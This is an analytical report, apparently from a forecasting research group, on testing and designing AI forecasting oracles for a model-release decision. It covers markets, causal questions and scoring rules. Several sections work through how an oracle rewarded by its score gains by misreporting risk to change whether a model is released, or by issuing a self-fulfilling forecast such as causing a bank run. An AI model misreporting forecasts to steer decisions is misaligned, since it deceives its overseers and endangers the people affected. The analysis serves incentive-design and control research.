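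The team must then round the humans' forecasts to the oracle's 11-step scale. If a superforecaster says 4% and the oracle must choose between 0% and 10%, part of the difference in their scores comes from the scale. On evenly spread estimates, this rounding adds only 0.0008 to the Brier score, but that is a sixth of Cassi's lead in August. The team should also keep the unrounded human forecasts, to measure how much the coarse scale worsens the score.

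A single model's forecasts should also be compared with those of a single person. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compares one model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's typical member. Suppose each of eight forecasters typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01 to a Brier score. If their errors are independent, averaging their forecasts reduces that to 0.00125. The improvement of nearly 0.009 is almost twice Cassi's lead, though the real improvement would be smaller because people who read the same news make some of the same errors.

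Combining forecasts also helps AI systems. In the spring FutureEval test, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros' combined forecast, while the team of ten scored −1.25. Larger teams were not always better, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The release team should therefore compare one oracle with individual superforecasters, and a group of oracles with a group of superforecasters. It should choose the members of each group by their results on earlier questions, as Metaculus did with its bots.

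If the team prefers a group of oracles, it has to combine their answers without giving readers more information than a single answer could carry. Eight answers from an 11-step scale can carry up to 27.7 bits. A simple program outside the oracles could take the median, round it to the nearest step by a fixed rule and delete the separate answers, so that readers would still receive at most 3.46 bits. The program should also take the median of the human group's forecasts before rounding. If the two middle forecasts are 13% and 16%, their median is 14.5%, which rounds to 10%. Rounding them first gives 10% and 20%, whose midpoint, 15%, is not on the scale.

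## Comparison with prediction markets

A prediction market also combines many people's forecasts, and anyone can read the result for free. Its contracts typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of 30%. If the release team found a market on its own question, an oracle would be useful only if its answers added information beyond the market price.

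### When a price is a probability

A trader who thinks an event 35% likely expects to gain 5 cents on each contract bought at 30 cents. Such purchases push the price up until nobody expects to profit on either side. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that the final price need not equal the traders' average belief. If all traders stake equal sums on the side they favour, a price of 70 cents means only that 70% of the money comes from people who think the event more than 70% likely. Their average belief could be anywhere from 49% to 91%.

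An outside reader mainly needs the price to be calibrated. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this with 353 million trades on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, by fitting the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

Calibrated prices would give a = 0 and b = 1. If a is near 0, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour of trading but 1.32 when the close was more than a month away. Prices of political contracts were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, with a slope of 1.73 beyond a month. Prices of weather contracts were too extreme in their last two days.

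If a contract on the team's release behaved like those long-range political contracts, and a were 0, a price of 25 cents would mean a risk of about 13%. A team that read the price as a 25% risk would delay when it should release. But the correction is rough, since Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes was statistical noise.

Long horizons can distort prices because a bet ties up money. Suppose a question closes in two years and the exchange pays no interest. A trader who is certain that the event won't happen could pay 95 cents for the opposite contract and collect $1 at the end, but a savings account at 3% interest would turn the 95 cents into almost $1.01. The price of the event can therefore stay at 5 cents even if everybody thinks it impossible. Fees have a similar but smaller effect. If each purchase costs an extra cent, a trader who puts the risk at 22% gains nothing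 by buying at 21 cents, so the error remains. Many markets also have few trades. The median Kalshi market in Le's data had 47 in total, so its price may reflect the opinions of a few people who have since stopped following the market.

Very low prices matter most to a team worried about catastrophic harm. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to calculate what buyers would have earned by holding their contracts to the end. For every dollar spent on contracts under 10 cents, buyers would have lost 19 cents. At that rate, contracts bought for 5 cents pay out only about 4% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and its sign depends on the method of averaging. The loss is 6% if each contract counts equally, but there is a 4% gain if related contracts are first grouped by event. The losses also appeared in markets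 without reported fees, so fees can't be the whole explanation.

Prices for combinations of events need extra care. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's bets on several games at once cost more than the product of the separate prices, even when the separate prices were almost perfectly calibrated. The excess grew with the number of games.

### Copying a price and adding to it

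A forecaster's score is hard to interpret if the forecaster can see the market price, even a calibrated one. ForecastBench gives entrants each market question's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that an entrant that returned this price unchanged would have had a Brier Index of 70.93 in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. When ForecastBench ran its own baseline models without the price, they typically scored 51.5, little better than answering 50% every time. With the price, they typically scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

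Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The model could have reached similar numbers without copying the prices, but forecasts so close to them can add little new information.

The team needs to know how much better it can forecast with the price and the oracle together than with the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group called Vaticinus Research that has not been through peer review, measures this with the equation

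log-odds of the event = a + b₁ × log-odds of the price + b₂ × log-odds of the forecast.

An analyst fits the equation to past outcomes twice, once with the forecast and once without it. The forecast's contribution is how much including it improves the average logarithmic score per question.

Suppose a calibrated market puts the risk of a bad release at 5% four times in five and at 30% otherwise. By following this price, the release team cuts its expected loss from 10 to 8. It also has the oracle that answers 5% or 15% equally often, which was worthless to it alone. If the oracle's evidence is independent of the traders' evidence, both among releases that go well and among those that go badly, the right combination adds the two log-odds and subtracts those of the 10% prior. When the price is 30% and the oracle answers 5%, this gives

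−0.85 − 2.94 + 2.20 = −1.59,

which is a risk of 16.9%, so the team releases. If the oracle answers 15%, the risk is 40.5% and the team delays. The team's expected loss falls from 8 to 7.72.

The oracle is less accurate than the market, with an expected Brier score of 0.0875 compared with 0.080. A system that copied the market price would also score 0.080 and so rank above the oracle, even though only the oracle helps a team that already has the price.

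In this example b₁ and b₂ are both 1. For a perfect copier, the equation has no unique solution, because any two weights with the same sum fit equally well. For a near-copier the weights are unstable, so the preprint relies on the gain in fit. That gain is biased upward, because adding any forecast, even a random one, slightly improves the fit to past data. With N questions, a useless forecast improves the fit by about 1/(2N) on average, which the analyst has to subtract.

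Showing an oracle the market price can improve its score but reduce the benefit of combining its forecast with the price. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the benefit of combining a language model's forecast with an outside forecast fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072 when the model saw the outside forecast first. A team that plans to combine the two should therefore get the oracle's answer before showing it the price.

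### The dispute over ForecastBench's market questions

The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters when it announced Cassi's lead on market questions in July 2026. In August, Dominus instead compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse, and none demonstrably beat the price after a correction for the number of tests.

Both results can be true. Comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters doesn't show whether either improved on the market price that both had seen, nor can we tell which of two entries is better just by comparing one with the market.

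The correction is necessary because some of 527 entries will look better than the market by luck. Dominus estimates that chance alone would put about two past the usual threshold, and exactly two passed it, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). He argues that these two should be judged without the correction, since other people had singled them out before his analysis. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters. The institute had singled out Cassi's system because it already led on these questions, so its p-value probably overstates the evidence.

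The test was also harder than beating the market price in the prompt, because its scores subtract the Brier score of the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. Over 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767, better than the earlier price's 0.0843. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applies the added-information test to 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. After the correction for small samples, language models improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 per question, and newer models did no better than older ones. Individual superforecasters improved it by an average of 0.091. By Kelly's formula, a gambler who bet on these forecasts at odds set by the recalibrated price would increase their money by about 0.1% per bet with the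 models and 10% with the superforecasters, before fees.

The human figure is based on 23 people in a single round, and some of their advantage may come from correcting known biases in prices. The models were mostly ForecastBench's own baselines, without the research tools that systems like Cassi's use. Entries from outside teams had an average advantage of 0.004, but it almost vanished without their best round. The preprint's results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest forecasting systems, and independent researchers still need to check them.

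### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

In November 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater published more favourable evidence in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that runs several AI agents on each question. Each agent searches the news and makes a forecast, then a supervising agent looks into their disagreements. A final adjustment moves the result away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

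The system was tested on 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. It was asked for a forecast at five dates in each market's life, which gave 1,610 questions. It was also tested on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions and on 64 live markets.

| Brier score | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions (76) | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
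| Actively traded markets (1,610) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Live markets (64) | 0.100 | 0.111 | Not reported |

On the 1,610 questions, the market price was more accurate than the AI system, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). A combination of the two was more accurate than either. It gave the AI system about a third of the weight (95% interval 12% to 47%), which suggests that the system's forecasts contained information the price lacked. The five questions on each market shared one outcome, so the full set provides less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

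Alur and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead of their log-odds. If the price is 25% and the forecast is 10%, weights of two thirds and one third give 20%. The same weights on the log-odds give 19%, which is on the other side of the release team's threshold. Neither method is always right, so the team should use past questions to choose one before applying it to a release. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also reports gains from combining the price with a model forecast, in markets about which words a speaker will use.

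Leaks of later information could have improved the AIA Forecaster's results on past questions. Its developers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such leaks, and their checks on ForecastBench questions suggested little effect on the score. The live test in August 2025 avoided the problem. The researchers withheld market prices from the system and blocked the websites of the most popular exchanges, and it still scored slightly better than the market. But the test covered only 64 markets, too few to show which was more accurate. If the differences between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, confirming a gap of that size would take about 660 independent markets. All the live markets had also closed by 26 August, at most 11 days after the test began, so the results show little about forecasts 90 days ahead.

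The first two rows of the table also show that the system's performance against the market depends heavily on which market is used. On ForecastBench's questions, the system beat the market price without seeing it, scoring 0.085. Seeing the price improved the score to the 0.075 in the table, and mixing the price in again afterwards made the forecasts slightly worse. Some of those "prices" are forecasts from websites where nobody stakes real money. A claim that an AI system beats the market therefore means little without details of the market's traders and volume.

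### Trading profits as evidence

People have also cited trading profits as evidence that AI systems beat the market. The founder of an AI forecasting startup told the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, gives the final sum as $1.94 million and ranks the return as the sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

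That ranking is a reason for caution, because the most successful of many traders will have been lucky as well as skilled. The money grew about 55,000-fold. A gambler with no skill who kept staking everything at fair odds would have roughly one chance in 55,000 of such a run, so about 18 in a million would manage it. Luck is a less plausible explanation if the profit came from hundreds of separate bets, which is how Astral Codex Ten says such systems can work. A full list of the bets, including those on any other accounts, would show how much of the profit came from skill.

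Less selected results are more modest. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. La Nación's *Los traders de IA ya están probando los mercados de predicción* reports that Arcada Labs gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days in early 2026. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, and they lost less over a shorter period on Polymarket. On Kalshi the models could trade only in a limited set of markets, which one of the researchers thought had hurt them.

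Even real skill at trading is weak evidence of how well an AI would perform as an oracle. A trader can search thousands of markets for a few badly priced contracts, but an oracle has to answer the question its users ask. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI traders profit partly through speed and diligence, without necessarily having better judgement than the best humans. Summer said he couldn't repeat his return, because his system had already taken most of the easy money. As more AI systems trade, prices will reflect more of what such systems can work out, and it will be harder for an oracle to add information.

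### Small advantages and missing markets

Rounding an oracle's answers to the nearest 10% can remove its whole advantage over a good market price. Suppose the price implies a 22% risk of a bad release, and the oracle correctly estimates 19%. The team should release at 19%, but on the 11-step scale the oracle must answer 20%, so the team delays, as it would have done using the market price. If the price is always off by three percentage points and the oracle's estimates are exact, the oracle's Brier score is better by 0.0009. Rounding worsens its score by about 0.0008, which removes nearly all of that advantage.

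Where a market price exists, the designers could make the permitted answers corrections to that price. A simple program outside the oracle could subtract the price from the oracle's unrounded estimate, round the difference to the nearest of −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6 points, and show readers only the result. The oracle would not need the price as an input. In this example the team would see −3, add it to the price of 22% to get 19%, and release. Five answers carry at most 2.32 bits, compared with 3.46 for the 11-step scale.

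Most questions about an organisation's own releases or experiments have no prediction market. Outsiders know too little about an unreleased model to bet on it, and publishing the question could reveal the organisation's plans. An internal market would have few traders, who would also have to guess whether the release would go ahead. For these questions, the team has to compare the oracle with something other than a market.

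The simplest substitute is a base rate. If four of the last 40 comparable releases went badly, the base rate is 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets' errors were smaller than those of simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. The blogger objects that professional sports teams are deliberately well matched, so even a large improvement in forecasting looks small in sports. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises a Metaculus survey of bot makers in which 40% of the top 15 prizewinners said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half.

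In-house forecasters are a more demanding comparison because they know about the model and its safeguards. They should record their probabilities before seeing the oracle's answer. The team can then run the same regression with the forecasters' probabilities in place of the market price, and use the oracle only if adding its answer makes those forecasts more accurate.

An oracle may add more on questions with few traders than on popular ones. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, the useful corrections from language models shrank as more people took part in a market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* likewise limits its conclusion to actively traded markets. But a company with 40 past releases has too few outcomes to detect a modest improvement, so it would have to test the oracle mainly on similar questions about other companies' models.

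## Forecasting what an action would cause

Testing an oracle on other companies' models is limited by the record, which contains only models that somebody decided to release. Developers hold back models that look dangerous, so nobody finds out how much harm those would have done. The release team's question, "How likely is harm if we release?", is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean the risk among models that teams choose to release, or the risk if this model were released regardless of what the team thought of it. A question about the weather doesn't have this ambiguity, because the person asking doesn't choose the weather.

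### Two meanings of "if we release"

Suppose half of a developer's models are sound, with a 2% risk of harm after release, and the other half have a hidden flaw that raises the risk to 30%. The team tests every model. Its tests stop 80% of the flawed models and none of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, the team can expect these results:

| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models developed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
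| Models released after testing | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Bad releases, with testing | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bad releases, if every model went out | 1 | 15 | 16 |

Among released models the risk is 4 in 60, or 6.7%. If the team released every model, it would be 16%. The first figure is a conditional forecast, the chance of Y in cases where X happens. The second is a causal forecast, the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes these as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)).

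Suppose a team tests 100 models, delays 40 of them and releases the other 60, four of which go badly. An oracle that gives each release a 6.7% chance of going badly is perfectly calibrated, but the team could easily conclude from that number that it can skip its tests. With the tests, it loses 20 for each delay and 100 for each bad release, an average of 12 per model. If it believes that any model has a 6.7% risk, it will expect to lose only 6.7 per model by releasing them all, but it will actually lose 16. The team can't see this mistake in the oracle's record, because the 6.7% stays correct until the tests stop.

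The same confusion can make a precaution look harmful. Suppose the team repairs the models it delays, cutting their risk from 30% to 10%, and releases them later. Harm then follows 10% of delayed releases but only 6.7% of prompt ones, so delay appears to increase the risk even though it made the delayed models safer.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would hurt the economy, and so asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win. A bad economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win and last into 2027. An accurate forecast would then give a bad economy a higher probability if the Democrats win, even if the election result had no effect on the economy.

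### Recovering the causal answer

A statistician could work out the 16% from the developer's records. The method is to estimate the risk separately for sound and flawed models, then weight each by its share of all models instead of its share of releases:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

This method learns from flawed releases, so it works only if some flawed models get past the tests and somebody later finds out which released models had the flaw. The calculation also assumes that flawed models that pass the tests are as dangerous as the ones the tests catch. If the tests catch the most dangerous ones, 16% is too low.

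According to *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), even an ideal predictor trained on such records will answer a causal question with the conditional probability unless it has the information for this kind of adjustment and uses it. The team should therefore include its test results in the oracle's input. If the oracle has these results and the team bases its release decision on them alone, the fact that a model was released adds no information about it, so the conditional and causal probabilities are equal. For a model that passed, both are 6.7%.

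For a model that failed, the causal answer is 30%, because only flawed models fail. But if the question includes the words "this model failed its tests and the team released it", the oracle may infer that engineers fixed the flaw first and give a lower number. The team could instead ask about harm "if we release this model tomorrow, unchanged, whatever the tests showed".

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast can be built from many conditional ones. The forecaster considers every combination of the background facts that might matter, such as the state of the economy or a war, and compares cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, too many for people to work through but manageable for an AI system. The method gives the right answer only if the list includes every important fact that affects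 both the action and the outcome. It also doesn't suit a low-bandwidth oracle very well, because a program outside the oracle would have to combine all 1,024 answers before readers saw anything.

Commercial forecasters already separate the two kinds of question. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends one tool for asking what happens if the world turns out a certain way and another for choices the customer controls, such as which supplier to use. The second tool forecasts the outcome of each option. Astral Codex Ten reported no known studies of how well such methods work.

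### When nobody can score the forecast

Even when the question is well worded, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty, because the oracle's answer determines whether anyone can score it. If the oracle reports a high risk and the team delays the release, nobody learns whether the release would have gone badly, so nobody can score the answer.

Whether the oracle gains by understating or overstating the risk depends on how the designers treat unscored answers. Suppose they reward it with 1 minus its Brier score after a release and nothing after a delay. An oracle that puts the risk at 42% gets no reward for answering 40%, because the team delays. If it answers 10%, the team releases and its expected reward is 0.65. Even at a true risk of 90%, answering 10% would give it an expected reward of 0.27. If the designers instead penalize the oracle by its Brier score after a release and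 don't penalize it after a delay, it can avoid every penalty by calling every release dangerous.

Prediction markets have a version of the same problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", which have a separate market for each possible action. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who wants to hire one of two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B 80%. A trader agrees with the figure for B but believes A's should be 70%. If she trades honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because her bets on A are cancelled. If she first pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and she profits from correcting A's figure while the manager gets the worse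 developer.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make every trader in a decision market report honestly, even if each trader considers only the profit from the current forecast.

Cancelling bets also brings back the first problem. If a market on harm after release refunds everyone when the team delays, traders can ignore the models that fail the tests. An accurate price would be about 7 cents, reflecting the 6.7% risk among released models rather than the 16% risk among all models.

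### Choosing at random

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that forecasters in such markets have an incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are, and the score for the chosen action is divided by the chance of choosing it. The paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives less likely ones proportionally more weight, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

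The release team could always release after an answer below 20%, and release one time in twenty after a higher answer. The oracle's penalty after one of these random releases would be 20 times its Brier score. Suppose it believes that the risk is 42%. If it answers 40%, its expected penalty is

0.05 × 20 × 0.244 = 0.244.

If the oracle answers 10%, the team is certain to release and the expected penalty is 0.346. The chance of release cancels out of the first calculation, so the oracle can no longer gain by changing the team's decision. The team doesn't also need to delay at random, because in this model it already knows what it would lose by delaying.

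The team can also answer the causal question by releasing models at random. If it chooses from everything it has developed, regardless of test results, 16% of the releases will go badly, rather than 6.7%.

The expected loss from random releases depends on how dangerous the models are. For the 2%/42% oracle, each random release after a 42% answer has an expected loss of 42, compared with 20 for delay. Releasing at random after one in twenty of these answers lowers the oracle's value from 4.4 to about 4.2. Over 1,000 decisions, the team would release ten models with a 42% forecast, and about four of them would go badly. If a bad release caused a loss of 2,000 instead of 100, the random releases would add an average of 41 to the expected loss after each 42% answer, about twice the loss from the delay itself.

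Making the lottery rarer reduces this harm but causes other difficulties. Chen and colleagues find that it raises the most the decision maker might have to pay human experts, because the payments grow as the chance of the action shrinks. An AI system's reward costs no money, but its scores become very erratic. If the chance is one in twenty, 95% of the answers of 40% earn no score, and the rest earn 20 times the normal score. The designers would need well over a hundred times as many questions to measure the average score as precisely as they could if every answer led to a release.

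The team might also refuse to act on the lottery's result. Chen and colleagues admit that managers prefer to hire the faster developer, so a promise to hire the slower one occasionally "is simply not credible behavior". If a company released a model because of a lottery, after its own oracle had rated the model dangerous, it would have trouble justifying that decision to the people harmed. If the oracle predicts that the team will back out, it again has an incentive to misreport.

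Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, has the same requirement. They point out that asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tries the treatment in those cases. Similarly, when nobody reads the forecast, the release team must release the model regardless of its test results. If the team releases only the models that pass, the oracle will learn to predict the risk among those models, which is again 6.7%.

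### Avoiding the lottery

Because the team knows the cost of delay, it can remove the oracle's incentive to mislead it without choosing at random. It can penalize the oracle by its Brier score after a release and by a fixed amount after a delay. On the 11-step scale, the fixed penalty should be 0.17, which is the expected Brier score for answering 10% when the risk is exactly 20%. The oracle then expects a smaller penalty from a delay than from a release only when it puts the risk above 20%. If it puts the risk at 17%, it will answer 10%, which avoids the needless delay that rounding to 20% would cause.

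But all answers of 20% or more now receive the same penalty, so the oracle has no incentive to distinguish 30% from 90%. The penalty also works for only one threshold. Othman and Sandholm designed scores with a similar property for a single expert advising on several actions. The expert's preferred action is always chosen, and the expert forecasts its outcome honestly, but the forecasts for the other actions may be wrong.

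Chen and colleagues extend this by asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast for each action. In the simplest version, the expert gets a share of the profit. An oracle that lost 100 points for a bad release and 20 for a delay would recommend release exactly when it put the risk below 20%, and its answer would take one bit. But this gives the oracle a stake in what happens, which designers who distrust it may not want. Its interests match the team's only to the extent that the points cover everything the team cares about. If the team counts only harm within 90 days, the oracle scores better by recommending the release of a model that will cause harm on day 91 than by recommending a delay.

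A milder action can reduce the lottery's expected loss. At a risk of 42%, releasing the model only to a few vetted customers has an expected loss of 20.8, so each time the lottery picks a limited release instead of a delay, the expected loss rises by only 0.8. The oracle would then forecast harm under limited release, and the team would have to judge how well that forecast applies to a full release. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for choosing between research projects. The funder pays for the project the oracle picks and for another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its pick did than the random one.

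*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. The score then doesn't depend on the decision, so the decision maker can take the best action. The release team might ask what share of 1,000 attempts to misuse the model will succeed in a sealed laboratory, which it can observe whether or not it releases the model. The forecast is useful only to the extent that laboratory attacks predict real harm, and the team has to establish that separately.

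### How well AI systems do on these questions

AI systems' good results on ordinary forecasts may not carry over to questions about actions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before the blogger spoke to its staff. The institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The blog gives no figures, and the systems have improved since then. The staff expected progress to be gradual and thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how they compared with an average person. Results from a new experiment were due within a few months.

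The institute can also score causal forecasts without a lottery, by asking about a game in which it can play out both branches. Lee and colleagues use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which computer players build rival states. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a state will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and run the altered copy.

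The researchers tried two changes on nine language models from 2025. One switched a state's government to a republic, and the other gave its treasury 500 gold. For every model, knowing about the change brought its forecasts closer on average to what happened in the altered game, by between 0.013 and 0.062. The models adjusted in the right direction on average, but they didn't necessarily forecast well. In a separate check of the switch to a republic, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the real change, its score worsened to 0.360, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

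The condition's wording can't explain that drop, since the empty condition didn't cause one. Opus may have misjudged what a change of government does, or the altered game may have been harder to predict. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, too small to settle how good the models are. Freeciv is also much simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow fixed rules. The published questions don't yet include conditional forecasts based on what naturally happens across many games, so they can't show whether a model confuses 6.7% with 16%. That comparison would be the most useful to the release team. The researchers also suggest replaying each game many times with different random events, which would let them score forecasts against something close to the true probability instead of a single outcome.

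More direct evidence of that confusion comes from models that forecast series of numbers, such as temperatures or sales. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* tested several of these on two physical systems whose controls the experimenters had set at random, so that the true effects were known. The models predicted effects two to five times too small. In artificial examples where the effect of an intervention could be worked out from the data, ordinary least squares, a standard statistical method, recovered all of the difference between two effects, while the forecasting models Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 recovered only 75% and 34%. Yet the researchers could read the true effect fairly accurately from the models' internal states, so those states contained information that the forecasts did not use.

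Language models may fail differently from these systems, which don't answer questions in words. But an error of that size would matter to the release team. Dropping the tests raises the risk by 9.3 percentage points, from 6.7% to 16%. An oracle that underestimated the increase by a factor of two to five would put the new risk between 8.5% and 11.3%. On the 11-step scale, it would answer 10% with or without the tests.

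### Forecasting AI progress

The effects of releasing an AI model are harder still to forecast, because forecasters have a poor record on AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In its most recent example, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, within the year.

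Some of the experts the blogger consulted saw no special problem in these misses. Unlikely things sometimes happen, and progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others. The misses between 2022 and 2026 may therefore amount to one large error rather than many separate ones, and they need not continue. Other experts suspected that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, while the people who did better on AI reasoned from broad theories, such as the theory that models improve regularly as developers use more computing power.

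If the forecasters were unlucky once, the team should take the oracle's numbers as they stand, but if the forecasters' method is at fault, the team should correct for a lasting bias. For example, if the true odds of harm are usually twice what the oracle reports, the team should delay when the oracle's estimate is above 11%, instead of 20%. On the 11-step scale, an answer of 10% covers estimates from 5% to 15%, so the team couldn't tell whether the estimate was above the new threshold. Underestimating what AI can do also doesn't always mean underestimating the harm, since more capable systems may help to build better safeguards.

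The bias is hard to correct by instruction. The institute's staff told the blogger that an AI forecaster asked to assume fast AI progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what follows from the assumption. Asking a conditional question instead, such as whether a policy would help if superhuman AI arrived by 2030, requires skill at conditional forecasting, which AI systems have yet to demonstrate. Whatever made them misjudge the pace of progress could also distort their forecasts of its effects. The release team can avoid part of the problem by asking about its current model, whose abilities it can measure, instead of asking what future models will be able to do.

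## When the forecast changes the event

Asking about harm "if we release" keeps the team's decision from spoiling the forecast, but the number can still change the event in other ways. If the oracle reports a 30% risk and engineers respond by monitoring the released model more closely, the risk falls below 30%. A published forecast reaches more people and may have larger effects. A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives an example of each. A forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. A forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win can keep that candidate's supporters at home on election day, which makes the race closer.

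### Fixed points

Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces p. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people hear it and act on it, so that f(p) = p. Tomorrow's rain has one fixed point, because the chance of rain is the same whatever the forecaster says.

Economists argued about fixed points long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. As Heitzig recounts, Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that such predictions can exist. For a yes-or-no event, the graph of f starts at or above 0% when the forecast is 0% and ends at or below 100% when the forecast is 100%. If f changes smoothly, its graph must therefore meet the line on which forecast and probability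 are equal.

If readers react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the release team asks for the chance of harm within 90 days but forgets to add "if we release". The risk after release is 42%, and the team delays for longer than 90 days if it hears 20% or more. Any answer below 20% leads to a release and a 42% risk, and any answer of 20% or more leads to a delay and no risk, so every forecast is wrong. The oracle's best expected Brier score on the 11-step scale is 0.04, which it gets by answering 20%, the lowest answer that delays the release. If the team's chance of releasing instead fell steadily from 100% after an answer of 0% to zero after an answer of 40%, a forecast of 20.5% would be correct.

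### A forecast of a bank run

Several fixed points cause a different problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

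The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. An oracle rewarded for its Brier score would print none of them. Its expected score is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which gives these results:

| Forecast announced | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
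| 50% | 47.6% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The oracle announces 100%, and the bank almost certainly fails. To see why this scores best, one can put f(p) into the earlier formula for the expected Brier score:

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The oracle normally can't change the first term, which measures how unpredictable the event is, but here it can. Announcing 100% adds a 0.003 penalty for inaccuracy but makes the run so likely that the first term falls from 0.090 to 0.051.

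Designers could remove the extreme answers and allow only 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The best available answers are 10% and 90%, which are both accurate and score 0.090. One probably saves the bank and the other probably destroys it. Because their scores are equal, the outcome depends on how the oracle breaks ties, or on any aim it has beyond its score. The restriction reduces the information an answer can carry from 3.46 bits to 2.32, but one bit is enough to choose between a run and no run.

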